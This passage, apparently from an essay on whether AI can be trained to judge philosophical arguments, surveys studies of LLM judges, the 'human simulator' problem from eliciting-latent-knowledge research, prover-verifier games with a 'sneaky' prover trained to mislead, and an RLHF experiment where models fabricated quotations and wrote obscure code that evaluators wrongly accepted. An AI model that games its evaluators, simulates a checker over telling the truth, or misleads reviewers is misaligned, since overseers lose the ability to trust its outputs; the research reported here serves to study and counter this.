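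Two of the critiques begin with the same claim, that the argument is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought". In one, the objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because premise 1 only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief, and someone who thinks that morality is an illusion can agree that she has it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. In the other, the objection is to premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

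Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, gave the faulty critique 0.9. In its written reasoning, it noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as though the premise asserted it. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and consider it fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They prevented some of these failures by getting models to reason more thoroughly, for example by putting worked examples in the prompt.

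Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument fails. A checker that graded only the verdict would have given them the same score and rewarded a system for reaching the right answer by a bad argument.

### Scores with and without thinking

Cooper and colleagues then had several dozen models rate the critiques. Their main measure looks at pairs of critiques of the same position. When a model ranks the worse one higher, its penalty is the gap between Cooper's ratings. The penalty is 0.02 for preferring a critique she rated 0.43 to one she rated 0.45, and 1 for preferring a worthless critique to a perfect one. They averaged this penalty over 856 pairs, grouped by position.

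OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scoring. Random scoring should incur about half of the maximum penalty, so GPT-5 incurred a little under a quarter of it. The rest of the ranking broadly followed general capability, with errors of 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.127 for GPT-4.1 and 0.158 for GPT-3.5. The weakest models did no better than chance. Capability might not have predicted the ranking, since companies also train models to please users and avoid controversy, and either could make them worse critics.

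On a second measure, which compares scores across all seven scales, GPT-5's scores were still further from Cooper's than those of her human colleague Caspar Oesterheld. Over the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, his average error against her first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The results for thinking are less expected. Some models have a mode in which they reason at length before answering, and other models come in two versions, only one of which does so. On the main measure, the errors were:

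| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B (two versions) | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B (two versions) | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
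| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, while the margin of error on each figure was around 0.02.

Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that this training does not generalize to conceptual questions. The table cannot confirm this. In the first six rows, thinking is a setting on a single model, so any benefit or harm from training on mathematics could affect both columns. The standard prompt also told models to think step by step, so even the models in the "without" column wrote out some reasoning. These rows show that extra reasoning when answering adds little. The last four rows test the guess more directly because they compare separately trained versions,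 and the thinking versions were better by 0.003 on average. However, three of the four best judges in the full ranking (GPT-5, o3-pro and o3) are OpenAI reasoning models. Size or better data may explain their rank, but their rank still counts somewhat against the view that reasoning training is useless here.

### Writing style as a shortcut

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well on their dataset without following the arguments. Language models' critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. The rating process hid each critique's source, but the raters could often guess it.

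Suppose that when one critique in a pair was written by a person and the other by a model, the person's is better 80% of the time. A judge that could only recognize machine-written prose would order 80% of these pairs correctly by always preferring the person's critique, which is in the same range as GPT-5's performance on the whole set. The 80% is invented, but the example shows that a low error alone doesn't establish whether a judge is evaluating the critiques or detecting their style. Pairs like the two Aunt Dahlia critiques are much harder to order by style, because they share an opening and differ only in which premise they blame.

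Other shortcuts depend on the scoring rule. The average overall rating is a little over 0.3, and only a few of the strongest models have a lower mean squared error than a judge that gives every critique the average. Training a weak model to reduce that error would mostly teach it to answer 0.3. The pairwise measure avoids this because a judge that gives every critique the same rating does no better than chance.

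If the dataset became a training target, the style shortcut would probably matter more. A developer might train a judge on the 951 rated critiques, then train a writer to produce critiques the judge scores highly. With so few examples, length and a human-sounding style would be among the easiest patterns for the judge to learn. The writer would then learn to produce long critiques that sound like the researchers, whether or not the critiques identified a flaw. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Testing on a held-out tenth of the dataset would not reveal the problem, because the same people wrote the strong critiques in that tenth.

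As precautions, Cooper and colleagues had models generate many critiques and added some that the best model judges disagreed about and some that those judges wrongly rated highly. A developer could go further by having one person restate every critique in the same plain style, or by pairing each strong critique with a near-copy that contains an error.

The human ratings could also drift towards the models' judgements. Cooper checked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges and sometimes revised her ratings. In the 52-critique test, she found that seeing the models' judgements helped little more than rechecking her own work, so the effect so far is probably small. But if a developer were training those same models on the ratings, a persuasive model could shift the ratings it is trained on towards its own judgements.

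### Two policies that agree on every checkable question

Even if a developer removed every stylistic shortcut and trained a system only on questions with reliable answers, the system could learn either to say what is true or to say what the checker will confirm. Both policies give the same answer to every training question, so training cannot favour either.

The argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault containing a diamond, while its owners watch through a camera. The AI searches for sequences of actions that lead to video that looks good, and some of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The owners therefore want to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there. They can train it to answer such questions in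 simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it still answers honestly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that would get a perfect score in this training. The "direct translator" works out what happened and reports it in human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training set contains no such cases. If the people labelling the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistake. Even without mistakes, it is not obvious which of the two systems training would produce.

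In philosophy, the checkable questions might be logic exercises, probability puzzles and settled problems about infinity. A system could do well on all of them either by saying what is true or by saying what the checker will confirm. If it were then asked whether a person survives the gradual replacement of their brain, the first policy would lead it to give its best answer or admit that it has none. The second would lead it to give the answer it predicts its readers are likely to accept. But if the checker in training was a program, there may be nothing for the system to predict, and we can't say how it would answer.

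The vault is in some ways an easier case than personal identity. Christiano and colleagues chose facts that are not "philosophically fraught", and they assume that the AI knows whether the diamond is there. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, but for personal identity there may be no fact in the AI's model to map. If the correct answer is the one that people would endorse after careful reflection, the two policies become more similar, since saying what is true then means predicting a verdict. They still differ because that verdict comes from people who have reflected for a long time, while the checker who trains the system has only an afternoon.

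*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems. In the paper, an agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally however its environment shifts, and honest if it reports what it considers most probable. If a checker's mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent trained on that checker's feedback is dishonest and simulates the checker. If a checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the checker. No method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can rule this out.

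The second theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training favors some solutions over others, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If a model already has a clear concept of truth, "say what is true" could be a simpler pattern than "predict this particular checker", which would need extra detail. There is some evidence for this, since strong models trained on weaker models' answers correct some of the weaker models' errors. But Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that systematic errors, such as agreeing with the user, are also simple patterns that training can pick up.

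Harris and colleagues tested a remedy that tells the model how reliable its evaluator is. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answers to judge. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so training often favored agreeing with a mistake. In one version, each prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set the label to describe an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a label the model had not seen in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Six of nine runs learned to follow the label, and three did not.

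They also trained a model on politically slanted articles, labelled by slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% when trained without the labels. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, although it refused more often. The labels repaired only part of the damage from the biased training. Philosophy is harder still, because the model presumably already knew how to add but may not know how to judge questions of personal identity, and a label describing a perfect judge can draw out only the ability the model already has.

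Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers feedback on behaviour, so a natural response is to look inside the system. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activations. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. This is encouraging for checkable questions of increasing difficulty, but the researchers could measure the 75% only because the harder questions also had known answers.

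### Which questions get into the training set

Checkability also determines which questions a system practises on. The philosophical problems with settled answers are mostly those that have a formal treatment, so they are unrepresentative of philosophy as a whole. In voting theory, a developer could generate thousands of checkable problems about whether a set of requirements is consistent, but none about whether those requirements capture what fairness is. A system trained on these problems would practise drawing consequences from premises but not choosing the premises.

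The model might also learn to treat every question as formal. Asked which voting rule is fairest, it could adopt a convenient definition of fairness and prove a theorem about it. The proof would be valid, and the only doubtful step would be the definition. Training on legal analysis as well as logic, as Carlsmith suggests, would help somewhat, because lawyers have to decide how a general principle applies to a particular case.

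Even in mathematics, training only on questions that are easy to check seems to limit a model's performance. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model scored 39.63 after training on easy-to-verify problems marked by a rule-based program. Training on harder-to-verify problems, which the program marked less accurately, gave only 35.67. When a language model did the marking instead, the harder problems gave 43.41 and the easy ones 41.18. So the harder problems were worth including once the judge was good enough. In philosophy, the available judges make mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia, and training would reward those mistakes.

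Developers can also mix the two kinds of training. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) found that combining mathematics problems with open-ended chat prompts, using one reward model for both, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. When the two kinds of training were done in sequence, the order mattered. Training on mathematics after training on the reward model lowered one open-ended score from 61.2 to 52.2. These scores measure how often an automated judge prefers an answer, so they show that a system can both become skilled at mathematics and give open-ended answers that a judge prefers, but not that those answers are right.

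### Does skill on checkable questions predict good judgement?

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small language models as judges. On eight tests with known answers, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, came first at 89.55%. The same judges then scored 80 open-ended conversations from a benchmark called MT-Bench, and Phi-4 dropped to ninth. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that always reasons at length, rose from fifth on the tests with known answers to first on the conversations, with a correlation of 0.57.

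Phi-4's ninth place on MT-Bench is weaker evidence than it looks that skill on checkable questions does not carry over. The reference scores came from two much larger models, and a judge that reasons at length might agree with them partly because it values the same things. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated by people, Phi-4 came first again, with a correlation of 0.52. Across all 16 judges, accuracy on closed questions correlated at 0.84 with agreement on SummEval and at 0.61 with agreement on MT-Bench. Skill on closed questions therefore predicted agreement with people quite well, at least for summaries, though people probably share more of a standard for judging summaries than for judging arguments about free will.

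A single judge's accuracy could still vary widely with the type of question. When the judges had to give a verdict in about a word, Qwen2.5-7B judged 95.9% of mathematical solutions correctly, but only 58.7% of solutions on three general reasoning tests. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it too heavily on mathematics. With room to reason, it scored between 76% and 85% on the same general tests, so part of the gap came from the short format.

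The best evidence that capability carries over to philosophy is still the ranking by Cooper and colleagues. Stronger models agreed more with expert judgements of philosophical arguments, although nobody had trained them on those judgements. This counts against the idea that checkable training produces systems that are good at mathematics and bad at everything else. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the objector needs, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in size, data and every kind of training, and the ranking cannot separate the contribution of mathematics and code from the rest. Some of the improvement may also come from better detection of style. Finally, no one had optimized the ranked models for this measure, and a proxy normally looks best before anyone optimizes for it.

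A more direct test would train copies of one model on different amounts of mathematics and code, then have each copy judge critiques rewritten in a uniform style. If the copies with more training made fewer errors, the objector would have a real but limited independent reason for trust. If errors stayed flat while mathematics scores rose, Cooper and colleagues' guess would look right.

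## Training for easy-to-check arguments: the prover-verifier experiment

Training a system only on whether its answers are right does not reward it for explaining them well. This hardly matters for a sum that software can mark. But when a question has no answer key, readers have little to go on except the explanation, so a developer may want to train the system to write legible arguments. The respondent on LessWrong wanted to narrow the gap in ability between optimizer and judge, whereas legible arguments would let a weak judge check a strong reasoner's work despite the gap. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics, where they knew the answers and could measure whether legible solutions were also correct.

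### Completeness and soundness

Their method is a game between two language models. The prover, a large model, receives a problem and writes a worked solution. The verifier, a much smaller model, reads both and gives the solution a score v between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this score convincingness. A prover is checkable by a verifier if the pair has two properties:

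- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: for every problem, and for any prover from the same family of models, the verifier gives an incorrect solution a score of 0.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to get without the other. A verifier that accepts everything is complete if the prover is good, and one that rejects everything is sound. Acceptance is informative only when the verifier has both properties. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by nine. If a cleverer prover gets 45% of its incorrect solutions past the same verifier, acceptance only doubles the odds.

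This is why the definition of soundness covers every prover in the family, including ones that try to deceive. Neither language models nor people achieve either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked instead for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited range of attacks.

### The two roles and the rounds of training

They trained a single prover to play two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, the prover's reward r(v, q) should satisfy two conditions:

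- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

The verifier's reward increases as its scores get closer to 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds optimally, the game's equilibria are the cases in which completeness and soundness both hold. The proof assumes that the prover can represent any function from problems to solutions, which no real model can do, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

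In the experiment, both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The researchers gave the two models separate halves of the problem set, so that they never trained on the same question. Each round then went as follows:

1. Collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Software decides which are correct by comparing the final answer with the known one.
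2. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. Train a prover in both roles against that verifier, using reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection for the next round.

Both models start over in every round, and only the collection of solutions changes. A trick that fools one verifier becomes a labelled example of an error for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a different trick.

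The reward that worked best breaks the theory's condition that fitting the role always comes first. It compares each solution's score with the average for that problem and role. A solution below the average receives −1 whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average receives the difference as a reward if it fits the role and as a penalty if it doesn't. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore receive a lower reward than a wrong one that is slightly convincing.

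Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets that condition, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could recognize a sneaky solution by its style without learning anything about errors. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout that training, whereas under the reward they preferred, such a classifier did little better than chance by the last round. Cooper and colleagues worried about the same shortcut in judges of philosophical critiques.

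### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Dropping four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in correctness-only training. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

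Prover-verifier training avoided this. Over the rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did as well on these solutions as on those from the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a prover that only made every solution look convincing would not have produced this result.

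But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone.

The sneaky prover's errors, by contrast, became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. In this pilot study, ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that a small model worked so well as a stand-in for people. People could check the solutions it could check and tended to be fooled by the ones that fooled it. The method therefore also produces a model practiced at misleading people.

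Training depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. It was similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers. At equal size, the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the provers were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused the result. If they are right, the respondent's remedy of closing the gap between optimizer and judge has a drawback, because it makes the judge's mistakes easier for the optimizer to predict.

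These results come from one set of fairly easy problems with standardized solutions. The software checked only the final number, so a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as correct. That seldom happens in arithmetic, but a bad philosophical argument often has a true conclusion, as with the faulty Aunt Dahlia critique.

### The reward without an answer key

To see what the game would do with a philosophical question, it helps to write out the preferred reward for a solution that beats the average score by a margin V:

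reward = (2c − 1) × (2h − 1) × V

Here c is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't, and h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. The first two factors only set the sign. If nobody can say whether an answer is correct, c has no value, and a developer who still wants to train on something has only V left. For a solution with a margin of 0.8, the rewards are:

| Role | Solution | With an answer key | Without one |
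|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The roles now differ only in their prompts. Training pushes the prover towards whatever the verifier rates as convincing, whether the prover is defending a true view of personal identity or a false one. In the general notation, r(v, q) has become v, so more convincing solutions still get a higher reward, but the reward no longer depends on whether a solution fits the role.

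Kirchner and colleagues ran this version as a comparison and called it "iterative Goodharting", because ordinary training on a reward model has the same structure. They gave the prover no assigned role and rewarded it only with the verifier's score. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse, and verifiers of a suitable size eventually prevented the collapse for a whole training run. In the pilot study, however, contractors became no better at judging the solutions.

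Even this version used the answer key, both to decide when accuracy had collapsed and to label the solutions for the next verifier. Open philosophy has no answer key, so the verifier would have no such labels. It could learn to predict what some judge finds convincing, but nobody could correct it when it accepted a false argument.

A developer could try to supply the missing labels with human verdicts, setting c to 1 when a panel endorses the conclusion. The game would then train the verifier to reject arguments for whatever the panel rejects. If the panel came from a society that approved of slavery, the helpful prover would learn to write clear defences of slavery, and the verifier would learn to treat the best arguments for abolition as tricks. Mistaken labels are in this respect worse than none, because they train the verifier to reject the arguments that could correct them.

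Another possibility is to play the game only on questions with known answers and hope that the model will also write checkable arguments on other questions. Kirchner and colleagues think training on a diverse set of subjects might achieve this, but they did not test it. They also mention replacing the missing labels with signals such as consistency.

Developers might also have software check whether conclusions follow from premises, and reward the helpful prover for valid arguments and the sneaky prover for invalid ones that look valid. This would probably make the inferences in arguments easy to follow. But like a consistency check, it wouldn't test the premises, so the argument that Bertie ought to marry Madeline would pass.

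### Fixing the answer before explaining it

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method lost accuracy because the prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to explain it to a reader. They suggested separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee have since done so. Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" with 7 billion parameters on correctness alone and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's rough working as a clear solution. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier was smaller than the solver, with 1.5 billion parameters.

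The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy on 1,024 test problems was almost the same as the solver's (56.9% versus 57.0%). Kim and Lee's re-run of the original method reached only 22.3%. That shortfall is much larger than the one in the original experiment, and the re-run used different models and settings, so the comparison probably exaggerates the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee add that the prover in their re-run could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

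Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples leaves some doubt about it. The problem is to find the total number of books borrowed from a library when readers borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator took five steps and showed the final addition. After eight rounds, it wrote that readers borrowed 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer, 168, without showing the addition. Kim and Lee count the shorter version as an improvement. Anyone can supply the missing sum, but in an argument about euthanasia, the missing step may be the one that readers would have disputed.

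The separation does remove one obstacle for philosophy, because checking that a translation is faithful requires no answer key. Anyone can compare its conclusion with the solver's. A developer could therefore train one system to reach philosophical views by whatever method works best and another to explain those views without changing them.

The translator's reward also depends on whether the solver was right. When the solver's answer is correct, a faithful translation that the verifier finds more convincing than average earns a positive reward. When the answer is wrong, such a translation earns a negative reward. The verifier also learns from known answers to reject wrong conclusions, even when the translation is faithful. Without an answer key, training can't apply the translator's penalty, so it rewards the translator for making the solver's conclusion convincing, whatever that conclusion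 is.

In mathematics, a false answer has no sound proof, so a capable checker can eventually catch a translator that defends one. Open philosophical questions, however, have competent arguments on several sides. Suppose the solver concludes that a perfect copy of a person is the same person, and the translator defends this in ten clear steps. If the translator could have defended the opposite conclusion equally well, then by Goldman's calculation the clarity of the defence is no evidence for the conclusion, because a clear defence would be just as likely if the conclusion were false. Readers also can't tell from the ten steps why the solver chose its answer. It might have learned that evaluators prefer that view.

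### Clarity as a reason to stop inquiring

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues that people often use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop examining an argument. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop when everything seems to fit together. He considers this a reasonable shortcut for people with limited time, but the feeling can occur without real understanding. Someone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop before they notice what is wrong.

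Nguyen cites studies in which people were more likely to believe a statement in a more legible font. He thinks a fuller imitation of understanding is even more persuasive. Conspiracy theories, for example, make puzzling facts suddenly seem to fit together and make each new one easy to explain. People who design such systems of thought have an advantage over honest inquirers, because they can adjust every detail for appeal without having to be right. The prover in iterative Goodharting has the same freedom, since its reward depends on v and not on q.

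Nguyen also explains why ethics is especially vulnerable to a misleading sense of clarity. It has no test as obvious as a collapsing bridge, so people who are misled may never learn to distrust that sense. He suggests training oneself to investigate further when an idea seems a little too effortless. This would help by prompting a closer look, but it can't settle which arguments are sound, because it would also make readers suspicious of the best honest explanations.

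He presents the link between clarity and the end of inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Kirchner and colleagues measured only whether contractors judged a solution correctly, not whether they felt that they understood it. But with 45 seconds per solution, contractors had to rely on quick impressions, and they judged the clearer solutions more accurately. Relying on quick impressions worked well while the training had an answer key, and the pilot study of sneaky solutions suggests how it could fail.

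Many philosophers would defend clarity because it exposes errors to other readers. Timothy Williamson (2006), in *Must do better*, a discussion of debates about truth and realism, argues that philosophers know more than they did forty years earlier because they have learned to state their intuitions with great logical precision. He wants them to model their method largely on mathematics. The Conversation's *Philosophy versus science versus politics* adds that philosophers are often emotionally invested in their conclusions and can easily evade refutation in their subject, so they have reason to avoid bluster and rhetorical point-scoring. Salmon's account of causation was definite enough for Kitcher to find counterexamples, but nobody could do the same for Langan's "generative grammar" if it is as informal as its critic found.

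Williamson and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to, because Williamson recommends making each claim in an argument definite enough for someone to reject, while Nguyen warns about a feeling in the reader. A prover trained for soundness has to make its claims that definite, but one rewarded only for convincingness can get just as much reward by producing the feeling. Nguyen acknowledges in a note that long projects shared by a community, as in philosophy and science, may work differently from the quick decisions of daily life.

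A community has the advantage that only one reader needs to find the flaw. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one of 100 readers will is about 99%. The argument has to be definite enough for someone to point to its flaw, and even that may not be enough. Researchers who study AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, worry about obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that even an equally capable opponent cannot locate.

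The calculation also assumes that different readers miss different things. A prover trained against a verifier or a panel is likely to find the errors that its judges most reliably miss. In the OpenAI experiment, errors that fooled the small model tended to fool people too, which suggests that some blind spots are widely shared. If an argument rests on an assumption so familiar in its readers' tradition that none of them thinks to question it, adding more readers from that tradition hardly raises the chance that someone will object.

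## Training on evaluators' approval: a 2024 experiment and its failed replication

Where nobody has an answer key, developers usually train on people's approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to raise its score from a reward model. Gao and colleagues studied this process with a larger model in place of the human rater, so they could not tell whether people would be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and reported that training made wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. A second group later found that the training setup had withheld information needed to answer the questions. They repaired one of the three settings and got the opposite result.

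### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is true correctness, which careful people without time limits can establish but which is too expensive to measure at scale. The second is human approval, the verdict of one person with limited time. The third is the training signal, a cheap automatic substitute for human approval. Because the training signal imitates people, it probably shares their weaknesses. A model that learns to exploit the signal might therefore mislead people too, even though no people judge its answers during training. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from earlier studies that produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive.

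They needed tasks where true correctness was known, and chose two:

- Reading comprehension: the model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or something like 3,750 words. It picks one of two answers and writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people without time limits had settled which answer was right.
- Programming: the model writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct if it passes every one of a set of tests, 34 on average.

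For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models as training signals. The "task-specific" model was trained on human verdicts about arguments for answers to reading questions. The "general" model was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

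The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who could program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

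### Approval without accuracy

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but evaluators approved more answers and made more mistakes. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
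| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Someone who tossed a coin would be mistaken half the time, so in the first setting the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators had skewed the averages, and found that most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. They also checked whether evaluators had tried less hard on those answers. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

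The trained models misled evaluators with fabricated evidence and code that was hard to follow. On a reading question about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with invented quotations containing statistics about national economic gains, and an evaluator gave the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also fabricated evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and evaluators who could not follow the code relied on testing it. One of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the model's attempt before training.

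Training removed the flaws that evaluators used to catch errors, such as inconsistent arguments or programs that crashed on obvious inputs. Readers of philosophy also rely heavily on inconsistency to catch errors, so a system could learn to stop contradicting itself without reaching better conclusions.

The researchers also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. A probe had earlier detected, almost perfectly, when a model with a deliberately planted fault was producing flawed code. On the model from this experiment, a similar probe did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to write programs that pass easy tests without any internal sign that a particular program was wrong, so the probe had no lie to detect. The probe's failure matters for anyone who hopes to use transparency tools on philosophical answers. Later researchers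 have relied on the result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), for example, adopted it in advance as the way to interpret a null result in one of its experiments.

### Training on correctness instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose in both tasks, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also mistook wrong answers for right ones far less often than when the models were trained on a signal that imitated human approval.

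In the reading task, this training did not improve the arguments, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Approval had risen when accuracy stayed flat, and here it stayed nearly flat although accuracy rose, so a developer who judged the two systems by approval alone would have released the worse one. Kirchner and colleagues saw the same problem in mathematics, where training on correctness alone produced solutions that people found hard to check.

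The appendix helps rule out failed reinforcement learning as an explanation of the main result. It is also relevant to the criticism that followed.

### The story the judge never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. They reran the general-reward setting with the original code and got the same pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. But they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

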